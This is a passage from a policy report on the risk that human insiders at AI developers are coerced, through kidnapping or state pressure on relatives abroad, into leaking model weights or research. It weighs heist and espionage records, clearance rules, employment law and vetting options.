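| Heist insiders coerced through a tiger kidnapping | at least 3 of 27 | 11% |

Coercion looks about 17 times as common in heists as in espionage based on the first and third rows, and about twice as common based on the second and fourth. The second comparison seems fairer for planning, though it rests on only three people in two robberies.

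### The Northern Bank robbery

At 10 p.m. on Sunday, December 19, 2004, three masked men came to the home of Chris Ward, an official of the Northern Bank. Two stayed to hold his parents, brother and girlfriend hostage. The third took Ward to the house of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, where two men posing as police officers had already tied up McMullan and his wife. At about 11:30 the gang moved McMullan's wife to another location.

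The gang then spent the night telling the two men, who both held keys, what to do at work the next day, and threatened to kill their families if they failed. The robbers left the house at 6:30 on Monday morning, and Ward and McMullan went to work as normal. At six in the evening, after everyone else had gone home, the two men let the robbers in. The gang removed cash worth about $60.5 million in 2012 dollars in two van trips.

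Eleven and a half hours passed between the gang leaving McMullan's house and the bank emptying. The two men spent much of that time among colleagues, but nothing they did stopped the robbery. The bank's security relied on more than one trusted person, so the gang took more than one family hostage.

Prosecutors later tried Ward for colluding with the gang. At the trial, the judge asked McMullan whether robbing a bank without dynamite was unlike the movies, and McMullan answered, "You just need to take someone's wife away from them." The court cleared Ward.

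In the Securitas robbery, a willing insider seems to have helped the gang choose whom to coerce. According to Sandia National Laboratories' teaching cards, the cash administrator who filmed the depot is also believed to have supplied information about the manager the gang abducted. The administrator had worked there for two months and had been hired after a ten-minute interview. An employee with little access can therefore still be dangerous if he knows who has more and where they live.

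### Cryptocurrency holders

People who hold cryptocurrency face much the same risk as McMullan and Ward did. Anyone who controls the private keys, the secret codes that authorize payments, can send the money in minutes, and usually no bank can reverse the transfer. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing these keys, and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency.

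Jameson Lopp, a security engineer, compiles the best-known public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders, largely from news reports. The list can show that attacks happen and how attackers carry them out, but it is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Nobody knows how many people hold large amounts, and a longer list for one year may reflect higher prices, closer press attention or more willingness to report. Many of the victims also own the money themselves, so the attackers are robbing them rather than making them betray an employer. The attacks support the idea that criminals turn to violence where one person can hand over a fortune at once, but they don't help to estimate how often employees are coerced.

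### One act or years of cooperation

The Northern Bank gang needed two people to obey for less than a day, and it held hostages throughout. A spy's handler usually needs the spy to keep choosing, copying and delivering documents for years. During that time the spy has to go to work, pass security interviews and turn up at meetings, and could confess on any day.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coerced insider has a 5 percent chance of going to the authorities in any given month, and a contented one a 0.5 percent chance. After one month, the chance that the insider has not reported the handler is 95 percent if coerced, only slightly below the 99.5 percent if contented. After three years, the chances are about 16 percent and 83 percent. Threats may therefore work well for a theft that is over within days and poorly for a source who is needed for years.

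Handlers seem to prefer reassuring spies to threatening them. Herbig quotes a CIA study according to which good handling serves "to stabilize and reassure the spy". Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed secrets to Moscow on and off for 15 years, complained to his handlers about their silence. Tai Shen Kuo, who collected American military information for China, took a Pentagon weapons analyst to restaurants, paid for gambling trips to Las Vegas and let him believe that the information was going to Taiwan. Since this worked, Kuo had little reason to make threats, which might have sent the analyst to the FBI.

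Coercion also works better for simple tasks such as opening a door, because a terrified person may be unable to do anything that takes more thought. In 1983 robbers at the Brink's-Mat depot near Heathrow Airport poured gasoline over two employees who controlled the vault. One was so frightened that he could not remember the combinations, which had recently changed, and the inner vaults stayed shut. The robbers got gold only because a shipment happened to be in the outer chamber.

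The exception is a coercer who can keep up a threat for years with little effort. Criminals have to guard their hostages, whereas a government can leave a spy's parents living under its control. One of the two main forms of coercion Herbig identifies worked this way during the Cold War.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Stealing model weights looks more like the Northern Bank case. One copy of the file is enough, and the thief can check it by running the model. An employee who already has access might need only a few commands. If thefts from AI developers follow the pattern of the heists, a substantial minority of insider attempts to steal weights could involve coercion.

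Two things weaken the comparison. If the company's systems limit how fast the file can leave, the theft may take weeks, which gives the coerced employee time to reconsider. Weights also go out of date as developers release new models, so a coercer who wants to keep up has to return to the employee and starts to face the same problems as a spy's handler.

Passing on algorithmic insights is closer to classic espionage. A coercer who wants to understand a company's training methods needs explanations, answers to follow-up questions and updates. He also depends on the researcher's goodwill, because she can leave out the detail that makes a method work, and he may find out only after an expensive failed experiment. Money, flattery or a job offer seems likely to work better than a threat. Still, a single document or an hour's conversation can sometimes reveal a valuable trick, and a state with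 power over her family could keep asking.

Spying may also be more like a one-off theft now than it was in much of the espionage record. Herbig recorded the forms in which spies passed information, and electronic files made up 3 percent of them for people who started before 1980 and 28 percent for those who started after 1989. A spy might now copy in an afternoon what once took years to photograph, which would make a short period of coercion more useful than it was when most coerced American spies were active.

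### What the records miss

All of these collections include only cases that somebody discovered. PERSEREC's database draws on public sources, so it also omits cases that an agency or company settled quietly. An employer may prefer a resignation to a trial that would expose its weaknesses, and a victim who complied has strong reasons to say nothing.

The way investigators catch spies probably skews the figures further. Some recent cases came from FBI stings, in which a person trying to pass secrets met an undercover agent. A coerced employee doesn't look for a buyer, so this kind of sting wouldn't catch them.

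If coerced spies were only a tenth as likely as others to end up in the database, the five whose main motive was coercion would represent 50, and coercion would account for 50 of 254 spies, or about 20 percent. Undercounting would have to be severe for coercion to be the leading motive. This correction doesn't change the figure for the period since 1990, because the database has no spies from that period whose main motive was coercion.

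The count can also be too high, because some people claim coercion to excuse themselves. Herbig warns that spies tend to describe their motives generously once caught, and she prefers evidence from the time of the crime where it exists. Her coders worked from published accounts without interviewing anyone, so some of the 11 may have exaggerated the pressure on them. Other spies may have acted under threats that never came to light.

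Parvez Latif, the owner of the Knightsbridge Safe Deposit Center in London, pretended to be coerced when it was robbed in 1987. Valerio Viccei, a customer, drew a pistol on him and appeared to force him to help get past the guards. Latif was an accomplice who had arranged for new guards and a camera fault, and he acted so convincingly that Viccei's own men learned of his role only at their trials. Ward's prosecution shows the opposite danger, that investigators may suspect a real victim of acting. An employee who has read about Ward's case might reasonably hesitate to report that she opened the door under threat.

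The absence of any public case at an AI developer is weak evidence that nobody has coerced an employee there, and weaker evidence that nobody will. Herbig's latest group contains 67 people over 26 years, or two to three a year across every US agency and company. Even if a tenth of them had been coerced, that would be about one case every four years. A handful of AI companies, whose models have been worth stealing for only a few years, could easily have had none so far.

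## State pressure on researchers through relatives abroad

A government can pressure a person abroad through relatives who still live under its control, a practice called coercion by proxy. China's use of it is the best documented, and in most known cases officials wanted someone to stop criticizing the government. Officials could use the same pressure to make an AI researcher hand over secrets, but there is very little public evidence that states obtain technology this way.

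### How officials reach someone through their family

Officials first have to identify the person abroad. Amnesty International's *On my campus, I am afraid* (2024) gives several examples from interviews with 32 Chinese students at universities in Western Europe and North America. One student, whom the organization calls Rowan, went to a commemoration of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown without giving her name or posting about it. Within hours, security officials had found her father in China and told him to keep her away from such events. Fourteen students said someone had photographed or recorded them suspiciously at events. Police showed another student's parents transcripts of his chats on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that many families rely on to stay in touch.

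An AI researcher would usually be easier to find than Rowan, since published papers list their authors' names and employers. Officials may already have the family's details. One student told Amnesty International that the neighborhood committee in his hometown, whose staff monitor residents, had asked his parents where and what he was studying.

Officials contact the family, usually through a call or visit from the local police, and the family passes on the message. ProPublica's 2021 article *Even on U.S. Campuses, China Cracks Down on Students Who Speak Out* gives the account of Zhihao Kong, a graduate student at Purdue University in Indiana. After he posted an open letter praising the students killed in 1989, his parents called him in tears. Officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, had told them to make him stop "or we are all in trouble". Kong still rehearsed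 a speech over Zoom for an online commemoration. Within days the officers visited his parents again, and he decided not to give the speech.

Relatives do not always reveal who is behind a request. One student's parents asked him to write them a letter promising never to take part in politics in the United States. He did not learn that police had visited them until his father held up a sign during a video call saying that someone was monitoring it. Amnesty International suspects that officials tell some parents to hide the state's role. An employer that asks staff to report contact with foreign officials might therefore not hear about this kind of pressure, because the employee may know only that her mother called with a strange request.

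### Threats and what follows them

Ten of the 32 students who spoke to Amnesty International said that Chinese officials had harassed their families. Those ten had attracted attention through protests, posters, online posts or interviews, so their share can't be applied to the roughly 900,000 Chinese students abroad. James Millward, a Georgetown historian who criticizes China's repression in Xinjiang, told ProPublica that he had seen no such aggression in his own classes and that most Chinese students "just want to get educated". Officials would have less reason to contact the family of an AI researcher who never discusses politics, unless they wanted something from her work.

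Amnesty International could not confirm that officials had carried out their threats against these families, and none of the students had a relative arrested. Officials have gone much further against more prominent people. In 2025 the Associated Press investigated the pursuit of Li Chuanliang, a former vice mayor who fled to the United States and publicly criticized the Chinese government. *A Chinese whistleblower now living in the US is being hunted*, the version published in The Independent, reports that the authorities detained more than 40 of his friends and relatives, including his pregnant daughter, and that three former associates died in detention. China accuses Li of corruption involving about $435 million, but he denies taking bribes or embezzling state funds. The foreign ministry said that Chinese authorities protect suspects' rights, handle cases lawfully and respect other countries'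 sovereignty.

The Associated Press also reports, based on Chinese state information, that China has brought back more than 14,000 people from over 120 countries through coercion, arrests and pressure on relatives. The total combines these methods, so it does not show how often people returned because of pressure on relatives.

Anna Kwok, a Hong Kong activist in Washington, testified to Congress in June 2026 about her father. The Hong Kong government had put a HK$1 million bounty on her after she testified in 2023. According to *Written Statement by Anna Kwok* (Kwok, 2026), the authorities arrested her father in 2025 and later convicted and jailed him in a case about an insurance policy he bought when she was two. Kwok is an advocate describing her own family, but an arrest and a conviction are easier to check than a reported phone call. The pressure has not stopped her from campaigning,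 but it may work on others. She says that bounties and threats led some supporters to stop speaking or attending events.

| Pressure on relatives | Example | Did officials go through with it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Police summoned relatives of two students for several hours | Yes, according to the students | Amnesty International |
| Jobs and promotions | Police warned that a student's activism would affect background checks on his relatives, having collected details of about 20 | Not confirmed | Amnesty International |
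| Money | Authorities froze the bank account of a dissident's parents after he attended a memorial in Australia | Yes, according to a policy brief | Amnesty International |
| Passports | Authorities revoked the passport of a Canadian activist's father | Yes, according to press reports | Amnesty International |
| Detention | Authorities detained relatives of Li, and jailed Kwok's father | Yes | The Independent; Kwok |

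Most of the confirmed retaliation followed public acts, such as journalism or activism, so it is little guide to what would happen to the family of someone who quietly reported a threat to her employer or the FBI. But a threatened employee may have heard only of the worst cases, and her employer cannot protect her relatives in China.

### Exit bans

An exit ban is a state order that stops a person, whether visitor or resident, from leaving the country. In 2018 Chinese authorities stopped Victor and Cynthia Liu, two American siblings visiting family, from going home. The New York Times reported that year that the siblings believed the aim was to lure back their father, a former bank official whom China accused of fraud. The ban lasted more than three years. An AI researcher who flies home to visit a sick parent, or whose children spend the summer with grandparents, runs a similar risk.

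In late 2021 the FBI told Arthur Liu, a Tiananmen-era dissident in California who is no relation to the siblings, that a Chinese intelligence operation was seeking personal information about him and his daughter, an American figure skater about to compete at the Beijing Olympics. Liu (2026) says in *Testimony of Arthur Liu Before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China* that he asked the FBI to hold off on arrests until she was safely home. The Justice Department announced charges in March 2022, after the Games. A threatened employee might also want the police to wait until a relative is safe.

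The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by American authorities as bargaining chips. This mainly affects people who live in China, so it isn't evidence of pressure on staff at American companies, but a researcher who moves back may find it harder to leave again. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to China. That phrase could cover both generous salaries and threats to someone's parents, so it gives little indication of how many moved under duress.

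### Other states and the overall count

Freedom House, an American human rights group, keeps the best-known count of transnational repression, its term for governments' attempts to silence people abroad. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 1,375 incidents since 2014, including 126 in 2025, of which 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations. At least 54 governments have tried to silence dissidents in other countries.

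The count covers only physical, direct incidents. A police officer's call to a student's parents in China would probably not qualify, so Kong's case would be missing. Coercion by proxy could be far more common than 126 incidents a year suggests, and the database cannot show whether it is rising or falling.

China was the leading perpetrator of transnational repression in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia, according to The Star's *'Transnational repression' worsened last year, says report* (2026). The law firm GYH (2026) notes that Freedom House's top ten also includes Turkey and Iran.

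Recent public evidence on Iran and Russia mostly concerns attacks on the exiles themselves. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe a US conviction over a plot to murder an Iranian activist, and a Russian prisoners' rights campaigner whom French police moved between safe houses. They say little about either government using relatives. Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of watching a defense firm's staff, allegedly made notes on employees' relatives, but no public account describes pressure on those relatives. Other states besides China also put pressure on people through relatives, however. Amnesty International cites a 2022 study by Dana Moss and others of "proxy punishment" in Middle Eastern diasporas.

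Immigration policy can add to the pressure. In 2025 US authorities deported dozens of asylum seekers to Iran and two men to Russia, where police promptly arrested both. An Iranian or Russian engineer on a temporary visa may worry that she could lose her visa if she reports a threat, which would put her within reach of the people threatening her.

### The National Intelligence Law

People who think Chinese nationals pose a security risk often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in 2017. It requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know about it.

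Many American officials read Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, as a duty to spy on request. The article makes no exception for citizens abroad, and other provisions allow intelligence agencies to work outside China and set penalties for obstructing them. The Chinese government rejects this reading. Li Keqiang, then premier, said in 2019 that China did not and would not ask its companies to spy on other countries. Defenders of the law also point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and people's lawful interests. The text leaves unclear whether "cooperate" could include handing over a foreign employer's files, and no published court ruling seems to have settled the question.

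Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law matters less for coerced insiders than the attention to it suggests. Kong's parents gave in to a warning from officers at their door, and the officers did not need to cite a statute. Officers could give the same warning if China repealed Article 7. The law applies to Chinese citizens, and China does not recognize dual nationality, so a researcher who becomes an American citizen is no longer bound by it. Her parents still are, and officials could tell them that they have a legal duty to help.

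A researcher is a coerced insider if she hands over files because she fears what will happen if she refuses, but not if she does so because she thinks the law obliges her to or because she agrees with it.

### Silencing critics and obtaining technology

Pressure through relatives probably works better for silencing people than for getting secrets out of them. A government can easily tell whether a critic has stopped speaking, and publicity about the threats may help it by frightening other critics. To get a training method from a researcher, it has to keep her cooperative and quiet about the threats. If she goes to the FBI, the government loses its source and its officers may be exposed.

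Still, the Ministry of State Security both pressures people through their relatives and recruits people to collect technology. Its officers visited Kong's parents. It also recruited Bin Wu, who smuggled American night-vision parts to China in the early 1990s, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Chinese Nationals Lose Appeal in Smuggling Case* (1995). The lack of public cases combining the two is therefore more likely due to choice or good concealment than to a lack of means.

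One case falls between the two uses. ProPublica reports that an intelligence officer in China phoned a graduate student at the University of Georgia and pressed him to inform on fellow dissidents in America. After the student made the conversations public, security forces harassed his family. Radio Free Asia's *China's Secret Police 'Recruit Students as Agents' to Spy on Activists Overseas* describes what appears to be the same approach, to a student named Sulaiman Gu. The officer wanted information, as someone coercing an AI researcher would, but about people rather than technology. The harassment was punishment, and the published accounts do not make clear whether the officer had threatened the family beforehand.

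One American prosecution involved both a demand for technology and an alleged threat to a relative. Chi Tong Kuok tried to acquire restricted US defense equipment, including an encryption device, and ended up dealing with undercover agents. According to Lexplug's *United States v. Chi Tong Kuok Case Brief*, he said that a man named Zheng had threatened to have a family member taken to a "black jail", or secret prison, if he did not cooperate. The trial judge did not let him present a duress defense to the jury. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the jury should have heard it. The ruling means that his account could amount to duress if true, but it did not establish that the account was true.

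The public record therefore seems to contain one such case, and it did not involve an insider, since Kuok was a buyer with no authorized access to an American company. There may be others, because court records are not indexed by whether a defendant claimed that someone had threatened his family. A defendant with relatives in China may also not mention a threat in open court for fear of putting them in more danger. But duress can reduce a sentence or even lead to an acquittal, so defendants have a strong reason to raise it.

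The defendants in the better-known technology cases had something to gain. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) links several of these cases to the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese recruitment scheme, including thefts by employees at General Electric and Coca-Cola. It cites a 2019 report that 600 of the program's recruits worked for American companies. The judge who sentenced Wu told him that he had acted out of "pure greed", according to The Roanoke Times' *Man Sentenced for Smuggling* (1993).

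Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the closest example of an insider at an AI developer. OODA Loop reports that prosecutors believe he began taking AI secrets in 2021, shortly after a Chinese startup offered him the job of chief technology officer. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

### What Gladstone AI and others claim about AI companies

The most detailed claims that China coerces AI researchers come from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. They argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that Chinese intelligence routinely pressures ethnic Chinese people, including some US citizens, through their family and financial ties to the mainland. The brothers interviewed more than 100 people, most of them unnamed, and redacted parts of the published text.

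| Claim | Who told them | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on relatives starts with limits on health care or careers and rises to confiscation and imprisonment | Unnamed intelligence professionals | Public cases show similar steps, but against critics and fugitives |
| Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they had to check in at set times | An unnamed former national security executive, retelling what a dorm's resident assistant had told counterintelligence staff | Very little, as they give no date, dorm or student |
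| Chinese universities have had access to unpublished Google research | An unnamed former senior intelligence official | Nothing, as he described the cases as non-public |
| "Well over 50%" of researchers at leading US labs are foreign-born | An unnamed senior researcher at one lab | It is plausible, but he is describing a whole industry |
| China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs | An unnamed former defense official | Nothing, and "penetrated" could include hacking and paid spies |

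The account of escalating pressure is the most credible because it fits what happened to Li's and Kwok's relatives. That makes it good evidence that the method exists, but not that officials have used it on AI researchers. Here the brothers link to the same court document they cite elsewhere for the Google engineer's case, which concerns a man with a job offer.

The Berkeley story is much weaker. It passed through at least three people before it was published, and the executive introduced the supposed punishments, such as a mother's insulin not arriving, with the word "maybe". Seven of Amnesty International's 32 students had received instructions before leaving China, such as to be patriotic, but Amnesty does not describe any instruction to check in at set times. There were 370,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2019. If even a tenth of them had to check in at set times, some of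 those 37,000 would probably have said so publicly.

Intelligence sources often cannot be named, and the brothers may well have heard convincing evidence that they couldn't print. Readers have to rely on the brothers' judgment, which others have treated with caution. The State Department told The Washington Times (2024) that an earlier Gladstone AI assessment, done in coordination with the department, did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one of many sources the department might use. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the 2025 report as "hawkish in tone".

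Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, put the chance that Chinese spies are already inside such companies at 90 percent, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harris brothers that the company's leaders know China has probably penetrated it, but said this was a guess and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Insiders' estimates deserve some weight because they know how easy it would be to steal from the labs, but that doesn't tell them whether anyone has. Any spies could also be volunteers rather than people acting under coercion.

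### What the 38 percent figure measures

In 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers working in the United States came from China and 37 percent from the United States, up from 27 and 31 percent in 2019, according to the American think tank MacroPolo. MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and assigned each a country of origin based on where they earned their undergraduate degree. Antena 3 reported that nearly 40 percent of employees at American AI labs are Chinese, but the figure covers researchers at all kinds of American institutions, including universities, and excludes most AI company employees.

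The figure also doesn't measure how many researchers are under pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China, and that 190 of those have close relatives there. If officials press one in 100 of the 190 and half of those pressed give in, the company has about one coerced insider. If officials press one in 10,000, only about one in 100 such companies has one. The share of researchers from China is 38 percent in both cases, and the result depends almost entirely on how often officials apply pressure, which nobody outside the Chinese government knows. Herbig's data on American spies suggests that the rate may be low, though she studied only US citizens.

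An undergraduate degree also doesn't show who has family within a government's reach. MacroPolo would count someone who moved from Shanghai to California at age ten and went to college there as American, even if her grandparents and cousins never left China. It would count a Tsinghua University graduate as Chinese even if his whole family now lives in Toronto. Any Iranian or Russian researchers would be in the remaining 25 percent, along with researchers from countries that don't threaten people's relatives.

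## Vetting rules and support for staff with relatives abroad

An AI developer worried about pressure through relatives could refuse to hire people from certain countries, vet staff according to what they can access, or exclude nobody and help anyone who receives a threat. It can combine these approaches, because each would miss cases that another might catch.

| Option | Whom it could stop | Whom it would miss | Main cost |
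|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude certain nationalities | Foreign citizens whose families live under the governments in question | Naturalized Americans with parents there, anyone whose spouse has family there, victims of blackmail or kidnapping | Many loyal researchers, and probably a lawsuit |
| Examine everyone's foreign ties | Most people with close relatives in a hostile country, whatever their passport | Anyone threatened through something other than foreign ties | Loyal staff, long delays, and intrusive questions for all |
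| Examine foreign ties only in roles with direct access to weights | The same people, in the jobs where one person could do most harm | Researchers who carry algorithmic insights in their heads | Resentment among those it affects, and some legal risk |
| Offer support and exclude nobody | Threatened employees who would report if they trusted the company | Willing spies, and victims too frightened to speak | Money and staff time |

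The invented company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 380 come from China, 190 have close relatives there and about one is a coerced insider. If 80 of the 380 have become US citizens, excluding Chinese nationals would remove 300 researchers and still leave about 40 people with close relatives in China. If the company examined everyone's foreign ties, it could lose 190 people to stop one coerced insider. If only 20 people can access the model weights, and they resemble the rest of the staff, checking only those roles would affect about four people, whom the company could move to other work.

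### Coxon's call for vetting and Triolo's objection

The best-known recent call for stricter hiring came from Jacob Coxon in an October 2026 podcast interview, where he put the chance of Chinese spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic at 90 percent. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he complained that the companies run no background checks on people working on what could be a superweapon. He said that staff do talk about spies, sometimes as a joke. He named no suspects and said he did not want a witch hunt. When the interviewer brought up Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI, Coxon said he did not consider Chen a spy.

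Coxon predicted that the United States would end up barring Chinese nationals from this work, which he found a little sad because they are his friends. Reports differ on how much he recommended. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he advocated mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. Infobae reports that he pointed to the rules for companies such as SpaceX, but admitted he was no specialist in security procedures and did not specify which ones he wanted.

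Paul Triolo, a China technology expert, called the claim irresponsible in a short social media post. UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon gave no evidence. The reports don't include a longer argument from Triolo, but the coverage gives his criticism some support. Antena 3 presented the accusation alongside the claim that nearly 40 percent of staff at American labs are Chinese, which extended a remark about unnamed spies to several thousand people. Coxon had tried to avoid this.

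Coxon's general worry is fairly common in the industry. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained some sensitive information from AI companies, and that they could be after a few lines of code. Lohn told a congressional commission that many AI developers are relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage. Neither he nor Amodei quantified the risk.

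It is unclear how little vetting there is. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the *Financial Times* it runs strict personnel vetting. The company may have tightened its checks after Coxon left in September, or Coxon may have meant the kind of investigation that governments carry out.

A background check can reveal a false identity, a criminal record or an undisclosed employer, but it would do little about coercion. To identify a researcher whose father the police might visit next year, the company would have to ask about him.

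### How US security clearances treat relatives abroad

The US government asks about relatives abroad when it vets people for access to classified information. They must meet the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issues as Security Executive Agent. The guidelines cover contractors as well as officials, so at an AI company they apply only to staff who need classified information for a government project.

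Guideline B of the 13 guidelines covers foreign influence. Under it, foreign contacts are a concern if they divide a person's allegiance or make her vulnerable to pressure or coercion. Having a foreign relative is not enough to disqualify anyone. Officials must find that the contact creates a "heightened risk", and they consider whether the country is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. They may not discriminate by national origin. In principle, someone born in Shanghai with no remaining ties there should have less trouble than someone born in Ohio whose parents-in-law live in Beijing.

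A recent case shows how strictly officials apply this. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the applicant was a man in his forties who speaks no Chinese. His wife, who became an American citizen in 2022, has parents, aunts and cousins in China. A judge granted him a clearance in December 2025, finding that the family's ties to the United States far outweighed its ties to China. The government appealed, and the office's Appeal Board reversed the decision in February.

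The wife cut her video chats with her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared her husband would lose his job. The board gave the couple no credit for the fewer calls, since she had cut them to help his application and her relationship with her parents hadn't changed. It also presumed that he shared her sense of obligation to them. The board wrote that his conduct and character were not at issue.

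The board's concern is coercion. It quoted a passage from a 2002 decision about people who betrayed secrets after "threats made by a foreign entity against a third party" they loved. An applicant with relatives in a hostile country therefore has what the board calls a "very heavy burden" to show that those relatives are not a means of coercion, even if they have no connection to the government. By this standard, about 190 researchers in the invented company would probably be refused unless they could meet that burden.

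### Working one applicant through Guideline B

Suppose an AI company wins a classified contract and wants to assign an engineer named Mei to it. She moved from Wuhan to the United States at 23 for a doctorate. She is now 34 and became an American citizen last year. She calls her parents, a retired teacher and a retired railway worker, every Sunday, and expects to inherit their apartment. Her brother works in the Wuhan tax office. She has an excellent record and has declared all of this.

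Officials would first ask whether her contacts create a heightened risk, and they would almost certainly say yes because her family is in China. They might also find a potential conflict between protecting secrets and wanting to help her family. She would then have to show that one of the mitigating conditions applies.

| Mitigating condition | What Mei can show | Would it help? |
|---|---|---|
| The relationships, the country and the relatives' jobs make it unlikely that she would have to choose between them and the United States | Her parents are retired | Probably not, because they live in China and her brother works for the state |
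| Her foreign ties are minimal, or her American ties so deep that she would favor the United States | Eleven years in the country, a career, friends | Probably not; a wife, a child and $400,000 in American assets did not save the man in the 2026 appeal |
| Contact is casual and infrequent | Weekly calls to her parents | No |
| The contacts are on US government business | Nothing | No |
| She has promptly reported contacts, requests or threats as the rules require | Nobody has approached her yet | Not yet |
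| Her foreign property is too small or routine to use as pressure | An apartment she may inherit | Perhaps, but it would only answer the concern about property |

Officials also have to weigh her whole life, including her honesty and record, but they must resolve any doubt against her. She would probably be refused. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, denied a clearance in July to a real engineer in much the same position. He had moved from China as a student in 2006 and become a citizen in 2022. His supervisor ranked him among the company's best employees. He spoke to his parents in China once or twice a week. The decision came more than 18 months after he applied.

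If Mei's family lived in Taiwan, the result would be harder to predict. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01677*, Benson (2024) granted a clearance to a man with a sibling and an uncle there. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01584*, Benson (2025) refused one to a woman whose parents and sister lived there and had a stake in a significant business. Parents seem to matter more than uncles, and family business interests make refusal more likely. Mei's best chance would probably be for her parents to move to the United States, out of the Chinese police's reach.

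Guideline B may be right for a government with many applicants and secrets that could get people killed if leaked. It has an obvious gap as a model for an AI company, because the government finds out that Mei is exposed to threats, turns her down, and does nothing about the threats. SEAD 4 does let officials grant a clearance with an exception when they can manage the specific risk. A company could do this more freely than the government seems to, for instance by letting Mei work on the model but not copy it without a second person.

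### What the law allows private employers to do

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin. Such an employer would break the law by rejecting an applicant because she or her parents came from China. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII does not bar discrimination by citizenship unless an employer uses citizenship requirements to discriminate by national origin.

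The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Engineers on temporary work visas don't have this protection. A company might therefore lawfully refuse all visa holders, although some federal courts read an older civil rights law, Section 1981, as forbidding this. Refusing only Chinese visa holders would look like national origin discrimination.

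Both laws make an exception for requirements that the federal government imposes, such as a clearance for a classified contract, but not for an employer's own opinion that a job is sensitive. A company that wrote its own version of Guideline B would also have to defend a test that mostly affects foreign-born staff. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing claims based on such unequal effects since a 2025 executive order, but employees can still sue.

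Defense and space companies often cite export controls to justify restrictions on whom they hire. Under the arms export rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export and needs government authorization. The Commerce Department has a similar rule for controlled civilian technology. These rules treat permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens, so they don't require a company to hire only Americans. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly citing export controls to turn away refugees and people with asylum, then dropped the case in February 2025. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its export checks discriminated against permanent residents.

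AI developers have a weaker version of this argument. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful unpublished model weights, but in May it said it was withdrawing it. Unless the department has since replaced the rule, a developer would struggle to argue that export law requires it to keep foreign staff away from weights.

No American law in force in late 2026 appears to require AI developers to vet their staff. The accord that Trump backed at the White House in September, under which companies monitor and audit their own AI systems, is voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, including by insiders, but leaves the methods to them. The closest thing to a vetting rule is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose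 AI, whose safety and security chapter commits signatories to background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has declined.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has tried focusing on one country, though as a prosecutor rather than an employer. It launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of the cases against academics were instead about whether they had disclosed Chinese funding or positions on grant forms. MIT Technology Review compiled 77 of the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted, though some cases were still open.

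Employers treated two of the scientists very differently. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over alleged omissions in a grant application, and dropped the case a year later. MIT paid for his defense. The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu, an engineer charged with hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA. After a jury failed to reach a verdict, a judge acquitted him in September 2021, and the university later offered him his job back.

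The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the last months of the China Initiative. Of these, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. People angry about the initiative may have been more likely to answer, and many who thought about leaving may not leave. But the team also tracked the addresses on published papers and found that the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving back to China had been rising steadily.

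The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had seen no sign of prejudice in the individual cases, but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. Staff at AI companies will also judge a vetting program partly by what it seems to imply about them.

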